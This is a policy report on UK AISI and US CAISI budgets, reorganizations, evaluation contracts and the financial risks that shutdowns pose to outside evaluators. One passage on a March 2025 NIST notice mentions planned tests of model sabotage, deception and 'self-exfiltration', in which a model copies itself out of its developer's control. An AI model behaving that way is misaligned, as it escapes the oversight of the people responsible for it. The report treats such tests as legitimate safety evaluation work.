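The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published UK AISI's £66 million budget for 2025/26 on 4 April 2025, three days after the financial year began. DSIT (2025) described the money as "continued investment". On 30 October, DSIT (2025) set out plans for £60 million in each of the next four years. In the furlough letter dated the same day, the US Commerce Department said it could make almost no new financial commitments.

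The British plan gave UK AISI steady but not generous funding. DSIT's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* listed its £240 million among new backing for science, although the institute's annual budget was about to fall by 9%. After that cut, the institute's budget would stay flat, while the department's overall research budget would grow faster than prices. With inflation at 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy about as much as £56.5 million in 2026/27.

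DSIT described the plan's figures as "a guide" and said it could move money between years, take it from programmes that spent too little, or stop funding work that produced poor results. Budgets can also change within a year. A budget memorandum published by the UK Parliament includes an extra £40.5 million for AI projects in government and a £14.5 million adjustment to a fund for medicines manufacturing. DSIT still compares each year's Estimate with the spending review, so MPs can see where the two differ.

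Officials may also need Treasury consent for unusual or contentious spending, even if their department has the money. DSIT aimed to save £32 million a year by 2028-29, partly by relying less on external contractors (National Audit Office, 2025). "Contractors" here probably meant consultants and temporary staff more than specialist evaluators, but a manager looking for savings might not distinguish between them.

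### Budget and staff before and after

UK AISI grew after its first year, though official figures do not show how much of the growth came after the renaming. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) lists more than 30 researchers on the technical team in May 2024. DSIT's annual report for the year to March 2026 lists over 100 technical staff and more than 30 models tested to date (DSIT, 2026). No official budget for 2024/25 seems to be public, so it is hard to tell whether the £66 million was a rise or a cut.

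In July 2026, Transformer reported that UK AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The funding ratio depends on which year of British funding is used and whether CAISI's loan is counted. The table converts pounds to dollars at the rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which gives £120 million as $161 million.

| UK AISI's budget | Compared with CAISI's $10 million appropriation | Compared with $15 million, including half the loan |
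|---|---|---|
| 2025/26: £66 million ($89 million) | 8.9 times | 5.9 times |
| 2026/27: £60 million ($81 million) | 8.1 times | 5.4 times |

"Almost six times" is therefore right for the year that ended in March 2026, if the loan is included. By July the British budget had fallen, and the ratio was closer to five and a half.

The staff claim is plausible but harder to check, because Transformer gives no headcounts. If UK AISI has just over 100 technical staff, the claim holds only if CAISI has about 33 or fewer. That fits the earlier estimate that $10 million would cover about 24 people, including overheads and computing, although the same money would support many more at NIST's lower figure for pay and benefits.

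If both claims are roughly right, UK AISI has nearly twice as much money per employee. British public salaries are also generally lower, so the institute probably has much more left to spend on computing, contracts and grants.

### What happened to outside work

There is no public record of UK AISI withdrawing a tender or cancelling a grant call because of its new name. Notices on the government's two contract websites, Find a Tender and Contracts Finder, mostly suggest that contracting continued as before.

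In October 2024, the institute hired a company called Smarter Society to administer a £2.3 million fund for outside evaluations of dangerous capabilities, according to Contracts Finder (2025). The contract ended on 31 March 2025, six weeks after the renaming was announced. That is the last day of the British financial year, so the budget calendar is a more likely explanation for the date than the renaming. It is unclear whether the institute renewed the fund.

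Work on chemistry and biology had also begun under the old name. Find Tender's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* lists a £950,000 project to develop tests of models' dual-use knowledge. *AISI ChemBio*, from Stotles, a company that tracks public contracts, describes an award for writing questions, setting grading rules and supplying experts to mark the answers. This award looks like part of the same project. The tasks resemble those in the virology example and fitted the institute's priorities before and after February 2025.

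Later that year the institute made larger purchases, including a £5 million contract for a research and evaluations partner. The notice on Find a Tender describes the institute's mission as minimizing surprise "from rapid and unexpected advances in AI", with no special emphasis on crime or defence. According to Stotles' *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, the supplier is Rethink Priorities UK, a research organization, and the work covers models' cyber skills and ability to act autonomously.

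A second contract provides volunteers and an online platform for about 20 human uplift studies and 20 to 40 "human impacts" studies (Find a Tender, 2025). The department concluded it on 21 August 2025 after receiving two bids (Find Tender, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The contract suggests that the institute kept its interest in how AI affects ordinary users when it dropped bias as a focus.

Smaller contracts also covered a wide range of subjects. RAND Europe received £348,959 to develop ways of monitoring AI risks in critical infrastructure, according to Stotles' *CNI Monitoring*. The government also paid Mila, a Canadian research institute, £720,000 to produce the next *International AI Safety Report*, according to Find Tender's *International Resource* (2025). This contract, too, was due to end on 31 March, so British contractors still face annual deadlines despite a multi-year budget.

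The clearest possible loss is in grants. In autumn 2024, the institute opened a grant programme for research on systemic AI safety, which concerns the risks that arise when society depends on AI. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reports that £8.5 million was set aside in total, of which £4 million would support about 20 projects at first, with more phases to follow. It is unclear whether the later phases ever opened, so the remaining £4.5 million is unaccounted for.

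Some of that money may have gone into a new programme, the Challenge Fund. The institute opened it on 5 March 2025, less than three weeks after the renaming (Contracts Finder, 2025). Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* puts its total at £5 million. According to the UK government, the fund covered AI failures in finance, healthcare and energy, as well as human oversight of AI systems. It therefore overlapped with the earlier programme, but no official source links the two. Contracts Finder (2025) listed the call again in July with the same closing date and grant sizes, so its terms do not appear to have changed.

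Later in 2025 the institute opened the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under human control. The UK government offered grants of up to £1 million, plus cloud computing credits. The AI Security Institute says that by February 2026 it had chosen the first 60 projects to fund, and that new partners had helped bring total funding to £27 million. The grants suggest that the focus on "security" did not push out longer-term safety research, although they do not buy evaluations for the government.

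Contract notices cover only work that reached the market. If staff had planned a study of bias in January 2025 and dropped it in February, they would not have had to publish anything.

### The move to the Cabinet Office

In July 2026, the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, made a much larger change by breaking up DSIT. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, UK AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister.

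In the House of Lords, Lionel Tarassenko warned that such a reorganization takes 12 months, or about three generations of advanced AI models, and asked for assurances that UK AISI would keep its momentum. The minister Ruth Anderson replied that AI would have its own minister attending Cabinet. She also confirmed the £9.22 billion budget of the main research funding agency, but Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* mentions no similar promise for UK AISI. The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the break-up a mistake, partly because three departments would have to work out who was responsible for what.

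As in the US, a move like this threatens new purchases more than signed contracts, but there is little evidence yet of how this one has affected UK AISI's purchases. Find Tender's *DSIT Continuation of Security Support Services* (2026) shows that DSIT gave Avella Security a short-term contract in June 2026 to avoid a gap in the institute's security support, but that was a month before the government published its plans. In September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting. The move might explain the delay, but so might a heavy workload or the summer holidays.

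On 24 October the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, and techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) lists the money among the measures in that month's Budget. Neither account gives the number of years the money covers. Spread over three years, it would raise the annual budget from £60 million to £100 million.

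### How far the comparison goes

The British case is good evidence that an institute can keep buying outside evaluations after a name change. It is weaker evidence that steady funding was the reason, because the UK and US institutes also had very different political support. A Conservative government founded UK AISI in 2023, and the Labour government that renamed it wanted to build on its work. In the US, Lutnick renamed an institute created under President Biden, whose AI policies he had attacked.

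UK AISI also had a stronger reputation to protect it. Transformer found that OpenAI and Anthropic, in the safety documents for their recent models, credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advised the Prime Minister on AI. A minister who cancelled its contracts would have had to explain the decision to companies and colleagues who relied on the results. Some of this reputation probably came from the larger budget, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

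A British-style multi-year budget would have made it easier to sign a contract in the autumn, but it would not have stopped officials from changing who ran CAISI or what it could publish. NIST had its full-year money from January 2026, yet the White House removed the institute's director in April and halted its public reports in June.

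## Which testing work was delayed or cancelled

NIST moved its deadline for bids on chemical and biological tests of AI models from 23 April 2025 to 17 June. This eight-week delay is the best-documented one for outside work that the US institute has tried to buy. NIST still awarded the work that August. There is no known US case of the institute cancelling an outside evaluation because of a late budget or a reorganization. For several planned purchases, however, it is unclear whether NIST bought, postponed or abandoned the work.

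### What would prove a claim

Showing that testing work was delayed requires both the date the institute planned to buy or receive it and the date it actually did. The planned date must have been set before the disruption began. A long wait alone is weak evidence, since a complicated purchase can take months even without a late budget or reorganization.

Work counts as cancelled only if there was a plan or agreement to do it and some sign that the plan or agreement ended. A "sources sought" notice, in which an agency asks companies what they could supply, comes too early to count as a plan. After reading the replies, NIST may decide to do the work itself or buy it through an existing contract.

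Showing that the budget or a reorganization caused a delay or cancellation takes further evidence. The best evidence would be an official's written explanation from the time. Timing can also help, for example if work stopped when funding ran out and resumed when it returned. But timing is a poor guide to early 2025. Between January and June, a new administration took office, Congress settled the budget almost six months late, the Commerce Department tightened its review of contracts, and Lutnick renamed the institute. Any of these could have delayed a purchase that spring.

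### Scale AI

Scale AI, which mainly sells training data to AI developers, announced a partnership with AISI on 10 February 2025. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* described Scale as the first outside evaluator authorized to assess models on the institute's behalf. The published terms look more like a research partnership than a government contract.

According to Scale AI, its research arm and AISI would jointly develop tests in subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and coding. Developers of any size could then have Scale test their models and decide whether to share the results with AISI and similar institutes abroad. Scale argued that this would save governments the cost of building their own testing infrastructure. Neither Scale nor FedScoop mentioned any government payment or explained who would pay for each test. By contrast, FedScoop noted that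 the Department of Defense had given Scale a one-year contract in 2024 to work out how to test its language models.

Scale promised more details for interested companies "in the coming weeks". Nine days after the partnership was announced, Axios reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs imminently, which would have removed much of AISI's staff. If the partnership had collapsed that spring, the layoffs would have been an obvious possible cause.

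There is no sign that Scale AI's testing work with the government collapsed. *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (Scale AI, May 2026) describes a division of labour in which Scale builds the benchmarks and runs the tests, while the government supplies subject experts and interprets the results. In October 2025, the company also announced a memorandum with South Korea's AI safety institute (Scale AI, 2025).

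Scale's account warrants some caution because the company argued in the same post that the government should commission more work from outside evaluators. Scale did not name any developer that had used the service or cite any published results from its work with CAISI. It also complained that the government still had no permanent, independent way to evaluate new models, which suggests that the partnership had stayed fairly small.

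The evidence does not support the claim that the partnership was cancelled, and "the coming weeks" is too vague to measure a delay against. If no government money was involved, a late budget could have affected the partnership only through the people at AISI who worked on it.

### The chemical and biological tests

NIST began looking for companies to build tests for chemical and biological risks from AI while its AI institute was still called AISI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeking Sources to Develop AI Risk Assessment Tools* gives 13 November, probably in 2024, as the deadline for replies to NIST's market research. NIST wanted question-and-answer sets for automated testing and new ways to assess what models could do.

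On 2 April 2025, NIST announced the purchase in *DEVELOP EVALUATIONS AND BENCHMARKS FOR ASSESSING CHEMICAL AND BIOLOGICAL CAPABILITIES* (2025) and expected to publish the full solicitation about a week later.

| Step | Date in the first notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Solicitation published | About 9 April 2025 | 22 April |
| Bids due | 23 April | Moved to 9 May, then to 17 June |
| Award | None given | 14 August |

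The bid deadline moved by 55 days. NIST never published a planned award date, so nobody can calculate whether the award was late, or by how much.

A late budget might explain the first two weeks. The President signed the full-year CR on 15 March, but the institute may not have learned its own budget until mid-April. The budget might also explain some of the nearly five months between the market research and the April notice. NIST called the work "a new requirement" with no existing contractor, and a cautious official might have treated it as a new start until the stopgap ended. But the budget is a poor explanation for the move to June, because NIST should have known how much money it had by then.

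On 29 May, NIST extended the deadline to June, replaced the main contact, and revised the description of the work and the instructions to bidders. Lutnick renamed the institute five days later and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, so officials may have been adjusting the purchase to fit the new mission. They may equally have been fixing problems that bidders had found, since NIST had already issued three amendments to answer bidders' questions. The notice still called the office AISI, and the subject of the tests did not change.

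NIST also warned bidders that it had "not yet" obtained extra approvals required by an executive order connected with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort. It could not make an award without these approvals. If they never came, NIST could cancel the purchase and would not reimburse bidders for their proposals.

NIST evidently got the approvals, because on 14 August it signed agreements with five suppliers: Battelle Memorial Institute, Deloitte Consulting, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science. Together the agreements allow up to $3 million of work over a first year and four optional years. Signature Science later announced that CAISI, as the institute was by then called, had selected it for work that NIST had advertised under the institute's earlier name.

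### An order during the shutdown

The five agreements are basic ordering agreements, which set terms in advance so that NIST can place orders more quickly. They did not commit any money, because NIST obligates money only when it places an order.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, received an order for about $331,800, according to Federal Compass' *AI ASSESSING CHEMICAL AND BIOLOGICAL CAPABILITIES BOA*, a commercial copy of federal award data. Federal Compass gives the effective date as 17 October 2025, in the third week of the shutdown. If the date is right, CAISI could still buy outside biology work while most of NIST's research had stopped.

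This is surprising but possible. NIST could have used research money left from an earlier year. It could also have used the Technology Modernization Fund loan, because the Fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future* lists building evaluation tools and testing models among the loan's purposes. The effective date may also differ from the date the contracting officer signed. The order's serial number contains "26" and ends in 1, which would fit an order placed at the start of fiscal year 2026.

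The order is good evidence that the shutdown did not stop all outside testing. It does not show whether CAISI had wanted to place it two weeks earlier, or to order from the other four suppliers as well.

### The cyber tests

HigherGov (2025) lists a larger order, worth up to $2.1 million, for CAISI's other priority, cyber-attacks. Analygence, a small business in Maryland, was to develop tasks for assessing the cybersecurity skills of advanced models from 1 September 2025 to 31 August 2026. The listing does not mention CAISI, but NIST's internal code for the order, OU00-25-NEW-055, is two numbers after the code for the chemical and biological agreements.

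NIST initially committed $813,700, about 39% of the $2.1 million maximum. The rest could be for optional tasks or later instalments. If the maximum covered a year of steady work, the first commitment would have lasted until about 20 January 2026. It would have funded Analygence through the entire shutdown and until about three days before the full-year appropriation.

NIST had not added any money to the contract as of HigherGov's copy of the record, which dates from roughly a quarter of the way through the contract. It is unclear what happened after that. By mid-October 2025, NIST had committed about $1.15 million to outside evaluators across the two orders. That is more than a tenth of the institute's annual allocation, although some of the money may have come from outside that allocation.

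### Three notices with no known result

On 5 March 2025, NIST (2025) asked companies whether they could help AISI test how well models write software and carry out AI research. NIST wanted tasks with data on how long human experts need to complete them. The subjects also included sabotage, deception and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of its developer's control. NIST expected to award a contract but said only that it "may" hold a competition. The notice contained no planned dates, so it is not evidence of a delay, but it shows that AISI was willing to start market research while a continuing resolution was still in force.

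On 23 September 2025, NIST's second notice, *Sources Sought Notice for Dataset Generation, Annotation, and Translation for AI systems* (2025), asked for companies that could create, label and translate data for testing AI systems. Replies were due on 10 October, the tenth day of the shutdown. If NIST had sent its contracting staff home, nobody could have read the replies until mid-November. A delay of about a month is therefore plausible, but NIST has not confirmed one, and the data may have been for a different AI programme at NIST.

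CAISI's search for a company to host AI models has the firmest dates of the three. Open-weight models can run on any suitable computer, so CAISI needed a supplier that could have a new model working within a few business days of its release. In *AI Model Hosting and Inference*, dated 24 February 2026, NIST expected to request prices by the end of March and award a contract by the end of June.

Two weeks later, NIST added requirements, including direct access to the computer chips, stronger security controls and a rule that all data stay in the United States. It gave companies six more days to reply but kept its target dates, which left NIST about two weeks to turn the replies into a formal request. It is unclear whether NIST met either date or bought the service.

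If the contract was late, most of the delay caused by the budget had probably occurred by February. The President signed the full-year act on 23 January, and NIST published the notice 32 days later, which is consistent with staff having waited to learn their budget. The new security requirements and the removal of CAISI's director in April could each have slowed the purchase after the notice.

### Work that went ahead

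CAISI continued to evaluate models through most of this disruption. In autumn 2025 it published a comparison of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with leading American ones. In April 2026, the month the White House removed CAISI's director, CAISI evaluated the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to NIST. It therefore had some way to run a large open-weight model two months before the planned date for its hosting contract.

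These evaluations are weaker evidence about whether contractors' work was delayed, because CAISI develops and runs many tests itself, according to NIST's description of the institute's cyber, chemical and biological work. CAISI's staff could have finished the DeepSeek reports on time while a contractor's tests were late.

CAISI also continued to form outside partnerships. It agreed to work with OpenMined on research into secure evaluations, as NIST's *Announcement* describes, and signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration to support testing of AI that federal agencies might buy. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI that covered joint research and tests before and after a model's release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

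The White House soon had that announcement taken down, pending the executive order on AI and cybersecurity, but this did not by itself end any agreement. Microsoft had published its own announcement, *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, and there are no reports that any of the three developers withdrew.

The clearest stoppage came in June 2026, when CAISI's public assessments stopped. Both the Wall Street Journal's report in Hindustan Times and Transformer relied on unnamed sources in reporting that testing continued internally. The public lost access to the results, but there is no evidence that an outside evaluator lost a contract.

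### The US cases compared

"Documented" here means official records or detailed news reports support the claim. "Plausible" means the timing fits and there is a known way for the harm to happen, but another explanation would fit too. Where a case has two grades, the second is for the claim that a late budget or a reorganization played a role.

| Work | What happened | Stated reason | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
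| Scale AI partnership, February 2025 | Scale still described it as active in May 2026 | None | No evidence of delay or cancellation |
| Software and AI research tests, March 2025 | Market research; result unknown | None | No evidence |
| Chemical and biological tests, April 2025 | Bid deadline moved by 55 days; five suppliers chosen in August | For the June deadline, changes to the work and instructions | Delay documented; cause plausible |
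| Cyber tests, September 2025 | Awarded, with 39% of the maximum committed at first | None | No evidence |
| Data for testing AI, September 2025 | Replies due during the shutdown; result unknown | None | Delay plausible; cause plausible |
| SecureBio order, October 2025 | Took effect during the shutdown | None | No evidence |
| DeepSeek evaluations, 2025 and 2026 | Completed | None | No evidence |
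| Model hosting, February 2026 | Award planned by the end of June; result unknown | None | Delay plausible; cause plausible |
| Agreements with three developers, May 2026 | Announcement removed; no reported withdrawals | Executive order not finished | No evidence |
| Public model assessments, June 2026 | Publication halted; testing continued | Putting the executive order into effect | Halt documented; cause plausible |

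For the June halt, the plausible cause is the White House's growing control over CAISI, not a late budget.

### Other explanations

The strongest alternative explanation for delays in 2025 is the Commerce Department's review of contracts. After taking office that February, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick insisted on personally reviewing every contract worth more than $100,000, according to Scientific American's *NOAA Has ‘Ground to a Halt’ amid Backlog of Unsigned Contracts*. Hundreds of contracts piled up at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the department's weather and oceans agency. Axios reported that officials signed one NOAA contract extension hours before midnight, and that contractors laid off workers while other contracts were stuck in review.

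Whether the same rule slowed NIST is less certain. Scientific American described it as covering any contract over the limit, while the three employees who spoke to Michigan Public (2025) described its effect at NOAA. If the rule did cover NIST, the AI agreements and the SecureBio order, both well above the limit, would have needed Lutnick's attention, as would even the $200,000 virology contract from the earlier example.

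NIST's warning about missing approvals makes it more likely that reviews affected the chemical and biological tests. On 29 May the notice still listed those approvals as outstanding, but they may not have delayed anything by then, because bids were not due for almost three weeks. It is harder to tell whether they delayed the award, which came 58 days after the bid deadline, because NIST had to compare the bids in that time as well as obtain the approvals. A review of this kind can delay a contract even when Congress has passed the budget on time and the office has not been renamed.

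At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance called for less emphasis on AI safety. Axios (2025) reported that observers expected AISI's focus to change even if it kept all its staff. A change of policy is a poor explanation for delays to biological or cyber tests, because the new mission favoured them and NIST later bought them. It is harder to tell whether policy delayed the tests of software and AI research. They included security risks such as sabotage, but some officials may have seen work on deceptive models as the kind of safety research they wanted to abandon.

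Disputes over who controls testing fit the events of 2026 better than those of 2025. The Journal reported that some officials saw the publication halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluations. A national-security memo from the same period mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but left out CAISI. Such a dispute could make staff hesitate to commit money, but none of the reports links it to a particular purchase.

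Hiring difficulties may have slowed several projects slightly, since NIST had fewer AI staff than approved posts in 2025. The change of contact on the chemical and biological purchase might have been due to staff turnover or just a routine reassignment.

Security clearances are a weaker explanation for these cases. An evaluator may wait months for a clearance before joining classified work, but CAISI's main role is to lead unclassified evaluations. The public notices for the chemical and biological tests do not mention clearances, although the attached documents might. For the hosting contract, NIST asked suppliers to protect sensitive unclassified information, which requires secure systems but not cleared staff.

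SecureBio's order was only about 11% of the $3 million ceiling, and it is unclear whether NIST ordered anything from the other four suppliers. If NIST ordered little, the reason may be that CAISI's budget was too small rather than too late.

### Why purchases can leave no record

NIST does not have to advertise every purchase to the public. It bought the cyber tests through an existing contract for cybersecurity and privacy support, so only companies on that contract could compete, and two bid. Other evaluators might never have learned that the work existed. NIST can also place orders with its five chemical and biological suppliers without publishing a new solicitation.

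CAISI can also get help without a NIST contract. If another agency hires the evaluator, the award may appear under that agency's name. Research agreements such as the one with OpenMined do not appear in spending data because they involve no federal payments to the partner. Classified work may have no public description.

Cancellations are hardest to see when they happen early. If a manager dropped a study in February 2025 because of the continuing resolution, before sending it to the contracting office, there would be no public notice of it. Even a published notice may be little help, because the government's contracting website marks it inactive 15 days after the deadline for replies, whether NIST has abandoned the idea, bought the work another way or is still writing the solicitation.

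The lack of a public award for model hosting is therefore weak evidence that NIST cancelled it, and the lack of announced cancellations is equally weak evidence that there were none. Two records would help settle the best-documented case. The revised description of the chemical and biological work, attached to NIST's notice of 29 May 2025, would show whether officials had changed the project to suit the new mission. The dates of the Commerce Department's approvals would show how much of the summer NIST spent waiting for them, but getting the dates would probably take a freedom of information request or an audit.

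## Why a capable evaluator might not bid

An evaluator that decides not to bid has no reason to tell NIST why. But the contract terms are public, and they show roughly what an evaluator would lose if the money stopped and which kinds of evaluator could afford that loss.

### Who pays when the money stops

When NIST signs a conditional contract before the new fiscal year's money arrives, the evaluator bears the cost of waiting. The FAR's *32.706-1 Clauses for contracting in advance of funds* requires such a contract to include *52.232-18 Availability of Funds* (1984), under which the government has "no legal liability" for payment until the contractor receives notice of the funds. The virologists from the earlier example could therefore win a contract in October, turn down other work and earn nothing until March. If they started before receiving notice, they would risk not being paid for that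 work.

A second clause covers one-year contracts that let an agency order services as it needs them, are funded by an annual appropriation, and run into the next fiscal year. NIST's research money does not expire each September, so evaluators are more likely to encounter this clause when another agency is paying.

Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the contractor's allowable costs instead of an agreed price. If the government funds the contract in instalments, the contractor must warn the contracting officer when it expects that, within 60 days, its total costs will pass 75% of the money committed so far. If the $3 million contract in the continuing resolution example were of this type, with $590,000 committed and spending of about $8,200 a day, the evaluator would have to give this warning on the first day of work. The evaluator may stop work when the money runs out.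 If it carries on, NIST can cover the extra cost later but does not have to.

The government can also issue a stop-work order. Under the long-standing clause, the order lasts up to 90 days, or longer if the contractor agrees, and the contractor must keep its costs down in the meantime. If the government lifts the order, the contractor has 30 days to claim extra time and money for any added cost. Contracts for commercial services don't include this clause by default.

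An evaluator may be worse off during a shutdown if nobody orders it to stop work. It might be unable to work because its government contact is on furlough, yet have no contract clause that clearly entitles it to compensation. The government could also argue that a shutdown is a public act that affects everyone, so it owes no damages as a party to the contract.

Finally, if the government ends a contract for its own convenience, the contractor can recover its costs, plus a reasonable profit on the work done, but no profit on work it had not yet done.

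| What happens | What the evaluator can usually recover | What it usually loses |
|---|---|---|
| The award waits for funds | Nothing before written notice | Wages of staff held ready; work begun early |
| An instalment runs out | Allowable costs up to the amount committed | Costs above that amount, unless NIST adds money |
| The government orders a stop, then lifts it | Added costs, if the evaluator claims in time | Costs it could reasonably have avoided |
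| A shutdown prevents work but nobody orders a stop | Uncertain | Possibly all idle wages |
| The government ends the contract | Cost of work done, profit on it, settlement costs | Profit on the remaining work |

An evaluator that borrows money to pay its staff during any of these events generally cannot charge the interest to the government.

### What the new rules change

The rewrite of the FAR is unfinished. Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) reports that the FAR Council, which is responsible for the regulation, had begun eight of 12 planned rule-makings by September 2026. On 9 November an OMB official said the work was "in the middle of being completed", according to MeriTalk's *OMB Pursues Major Overhaul of Federal Purchasing Rules, Government Systems* (2026). Until it is finished, an evaluator has to check the clauses in the solicitation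 itself and cannot rely on the published regulation.

Under one proposal, contractors would have 90 days instead of a year to submit a settlement claim for their costs after a termination for convenience, according to Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Proposes 90 Day Deadline for Termination Settlement Proposals* (2026). The claim would need as much information as before, including every subcontractor's costs, and contractors would have to request any extension within 60 days. The article's main concern is large programmes with several layers of subcontractors. An evaluator with six staff would have far fewer costs to add up, but it might have no accountant who had prepared such a claim.

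The deadline would not apply directly to commercial services, though contracting officers might copy it. The same proposal would end mandatory audits of large settlement claims and base the decision to audit on risk. OMB (2026) says this approach has already saved months on lower-risk settlements, which would help a small organization waiting to be paid.

Another proposal would reduce the risk of losing an option year to a shutdown. If the deadline for using the option fell during a funding lapse, the agency and the contractor could agree to delay it, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAR Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul* (2026). The evaluator would still have to pay its staff until the government reopened.

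Small evaluators may also find it harder to get paid in advance. The GSA has told its buyers to follow the rewritten rules on contract financing, which drop a list of cases where advance payments might be appropriate. The list included research contracts with non-profit institutions and contracts with financially weak firms whose skills an agency needed. Officials can still approve such payments, since the GSA describes the list as illustrative and not required by law.

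The largest policy change came on 30 April 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14402, *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (Federal Register, 2026), which made fixed-price contracts the default. According to the order, paying contractors' costs gives them little reason to control spending. But a firm fixed price places "maximum risk and full responsibility for all costs" on the contractor, according to the FAR, as quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *Executive Order Directs Agencies to Default to Fixed-Price (and Performance-Based) Contracting*. If a shutdown stretches six months of work to seven and a half, the price stays the same unless another clause allows an adjustment.

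The order probably restricts AI testing less than it appears to. At the Commerce Department, the agency head has to approve a contract without a fixed price only if it is worth more than $10 million, the US institute's whole annual allocation. Research and development contracts of any size are exempt. Designing a new kind of uplift study might qualify as research, but running an existing test on a new model looks more like an ordinary service.

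*Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402* (Rhodes, Tenaglia and colleagues, 2026) told agencies to apply the policy from 15 July. It treats level-of-effort contracts, a type of fixed-price contract, almost as if they had no fixed price. Under these contracts, the government pays a set amount for an agreed quantity of work, such as 500 hours of red-teaming, when the work can't be defined precisely in advance. Above $10 million, they now need the same high-level approval as contracts without a fixed price. National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Implements Fixed-Price Contracting Preference Under FAR Part 16* (2026) also notes that they are included.

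For contracts below $10 million, contracting officers still have a practical reason to prefer a firm fixed price. They have to explain in the contract file why they want to pay by the hour or reimburse costs, but they generally don't have to explain a firm fixed price, except for research and major systems. A fixed price can also suit a small evaluator, because cost-reimbursement contracts require the contractor to have an accounting system that the government considers adequate.

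### Six people, 43 days

Suppose an evaluator whose six staff together cost $1.8 million a year wins a $1 million fixed-price contract. The work takes them six months and costs $900,000, which leaves a fee of $100,000. A shutdown then stops the work for 43 days, as long as the one in autumn 2025.

If the evaluator keeps paying its staff and has nothing else for them to do, it loses $1.8 million × 43/365, or about $212,000, which is more than twice the fee. Just over 20 idle days would use up the fee. Even if the team could work for the first two weeks on instructions it already had, the remaining 29 days would cost about $143,000.

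Whether bidding is profitable depends on how likely the stoppage is and how much of the team can move to other paid work. The table assumes that the government eventually pays the full price, charges the evaluator nothing for lateness and does not compensate it for idle time.

| Share of the team with other paid work | Expected profit: 1-in-6 chance of a stoppage | Expected profit: 1-in-2 chance | Profit if the stoppage is certain |
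|---|---|---|---|
| None | $65,000 | −$6,000 | −$112,000 |
| Half | $82,000 | $47,000 | −$6,000 |
| 80% | $93,000 | $79,000 | $58,000 |

If the evaluator has no other work for its team, it breaks even at a 47% chance of a stoppage. If it can reassign slightly more than half the team, it makes money even when a shutdown is certain. Recovering half the idle wages through a claim would have the same effect on profit as reassigning half the team, but the money could arrive months later.

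The 1-in-6 figure is a rough estimate based on fiscal years 2024 to 2026, when one lapse interrupted NIST's funding. A six-month contract that started on a random day in those three years had about a 17% chance of still being under way when the lapse began. One lapse in three years is too little evidence for a reliable forecast. The risk also depends heavily on the start date, since every six-month contract that began between early April and the end of September 2025 was under way when the lapse began.

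These calculations leave out the cost of bidding. If a proposal costs $20,000 to write and the evaluator wins one competition in three, it spends an average of $60,000 on proposals for each contract it wins. An evaluator with no other work would then expect a profit of only about $5,000 at a 1-in-6 risk of a shutdown, and would expect to lose money if the risk exceeded 19%. In this example, bidding costs reduce the expected profit more than the shutdown risk does, and together they nearly eliminate it.

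An evaluator could also run out of cash on a contract with a positive expected profit. If it were paid only when it delivered the finished test, it would have to find $900,000 for the work and $212,000 for the idle period before it received anything. A charity with $1 million in the bank could not finish the job without a loan. Monthly deliveries and payments would reduce the problem. If each payment took a month to arrive, the evaluator would typically be owed about two months of costs, or $300,000, and would need roughly $512,000 in all to get through the shutdown.

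### Who can afford to wait

Evaluators differ in ways that matter more than their legal form. Battelle, one of NIST's five chemical and biological suppliers, is a non-profit, but it manages national laboratories and its finances have little in common with those of a 20-person charity.

| Type of evaluator | Cash reserves | Other work for idle staff | Main reasons to work with government |
|---|---|---|---|
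| Large contractor | Usually ample | Many contracts, though a shutdown may stop several at once | Revenue, follow-on work |
| Start-up | Varies with its latest investment | Good if AI developers are customers | Reputation, early access to a new market |
| University | Often large, but tied to particular uses | Teaching and existing research grants | Research questions, publications, training |
| Small non-profit | Often limited or reserved for named projects | Depends on donors' terms | Public benefit, influence on standards |

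A large contractor can move a chemist from a stopped AI project to one that is already funded. It can also spread the cost of unsuccessful bids across many contracts. A six-person team is a small part of its payroll, so the risk of an idle team, as in the example, would hardly affect its decision. It might still ignore a $200,000 contract because the fee is too small to justify a senior manager's time.

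A start-up may be able to reassign staff quickly if AI companies pay it for testing or data. If it keeps them free for a delayed government contract instead, it has to turn down commercial work. Its investors may also prefer customers that sign contracts within weeks. An early-stage firm with only nine months of cash has little reason to accept a four-month delay.

Universities can keep professors on the payroll through a shutdown, but a postdoctoral researcher whose salary comes from the contract is more likely to lose pay. The university can't rely on federal grants to cover that salary when the same lapse has stopped other science agencies from making awards. A university that can publish the results may accept a contract with little or no financial margin.

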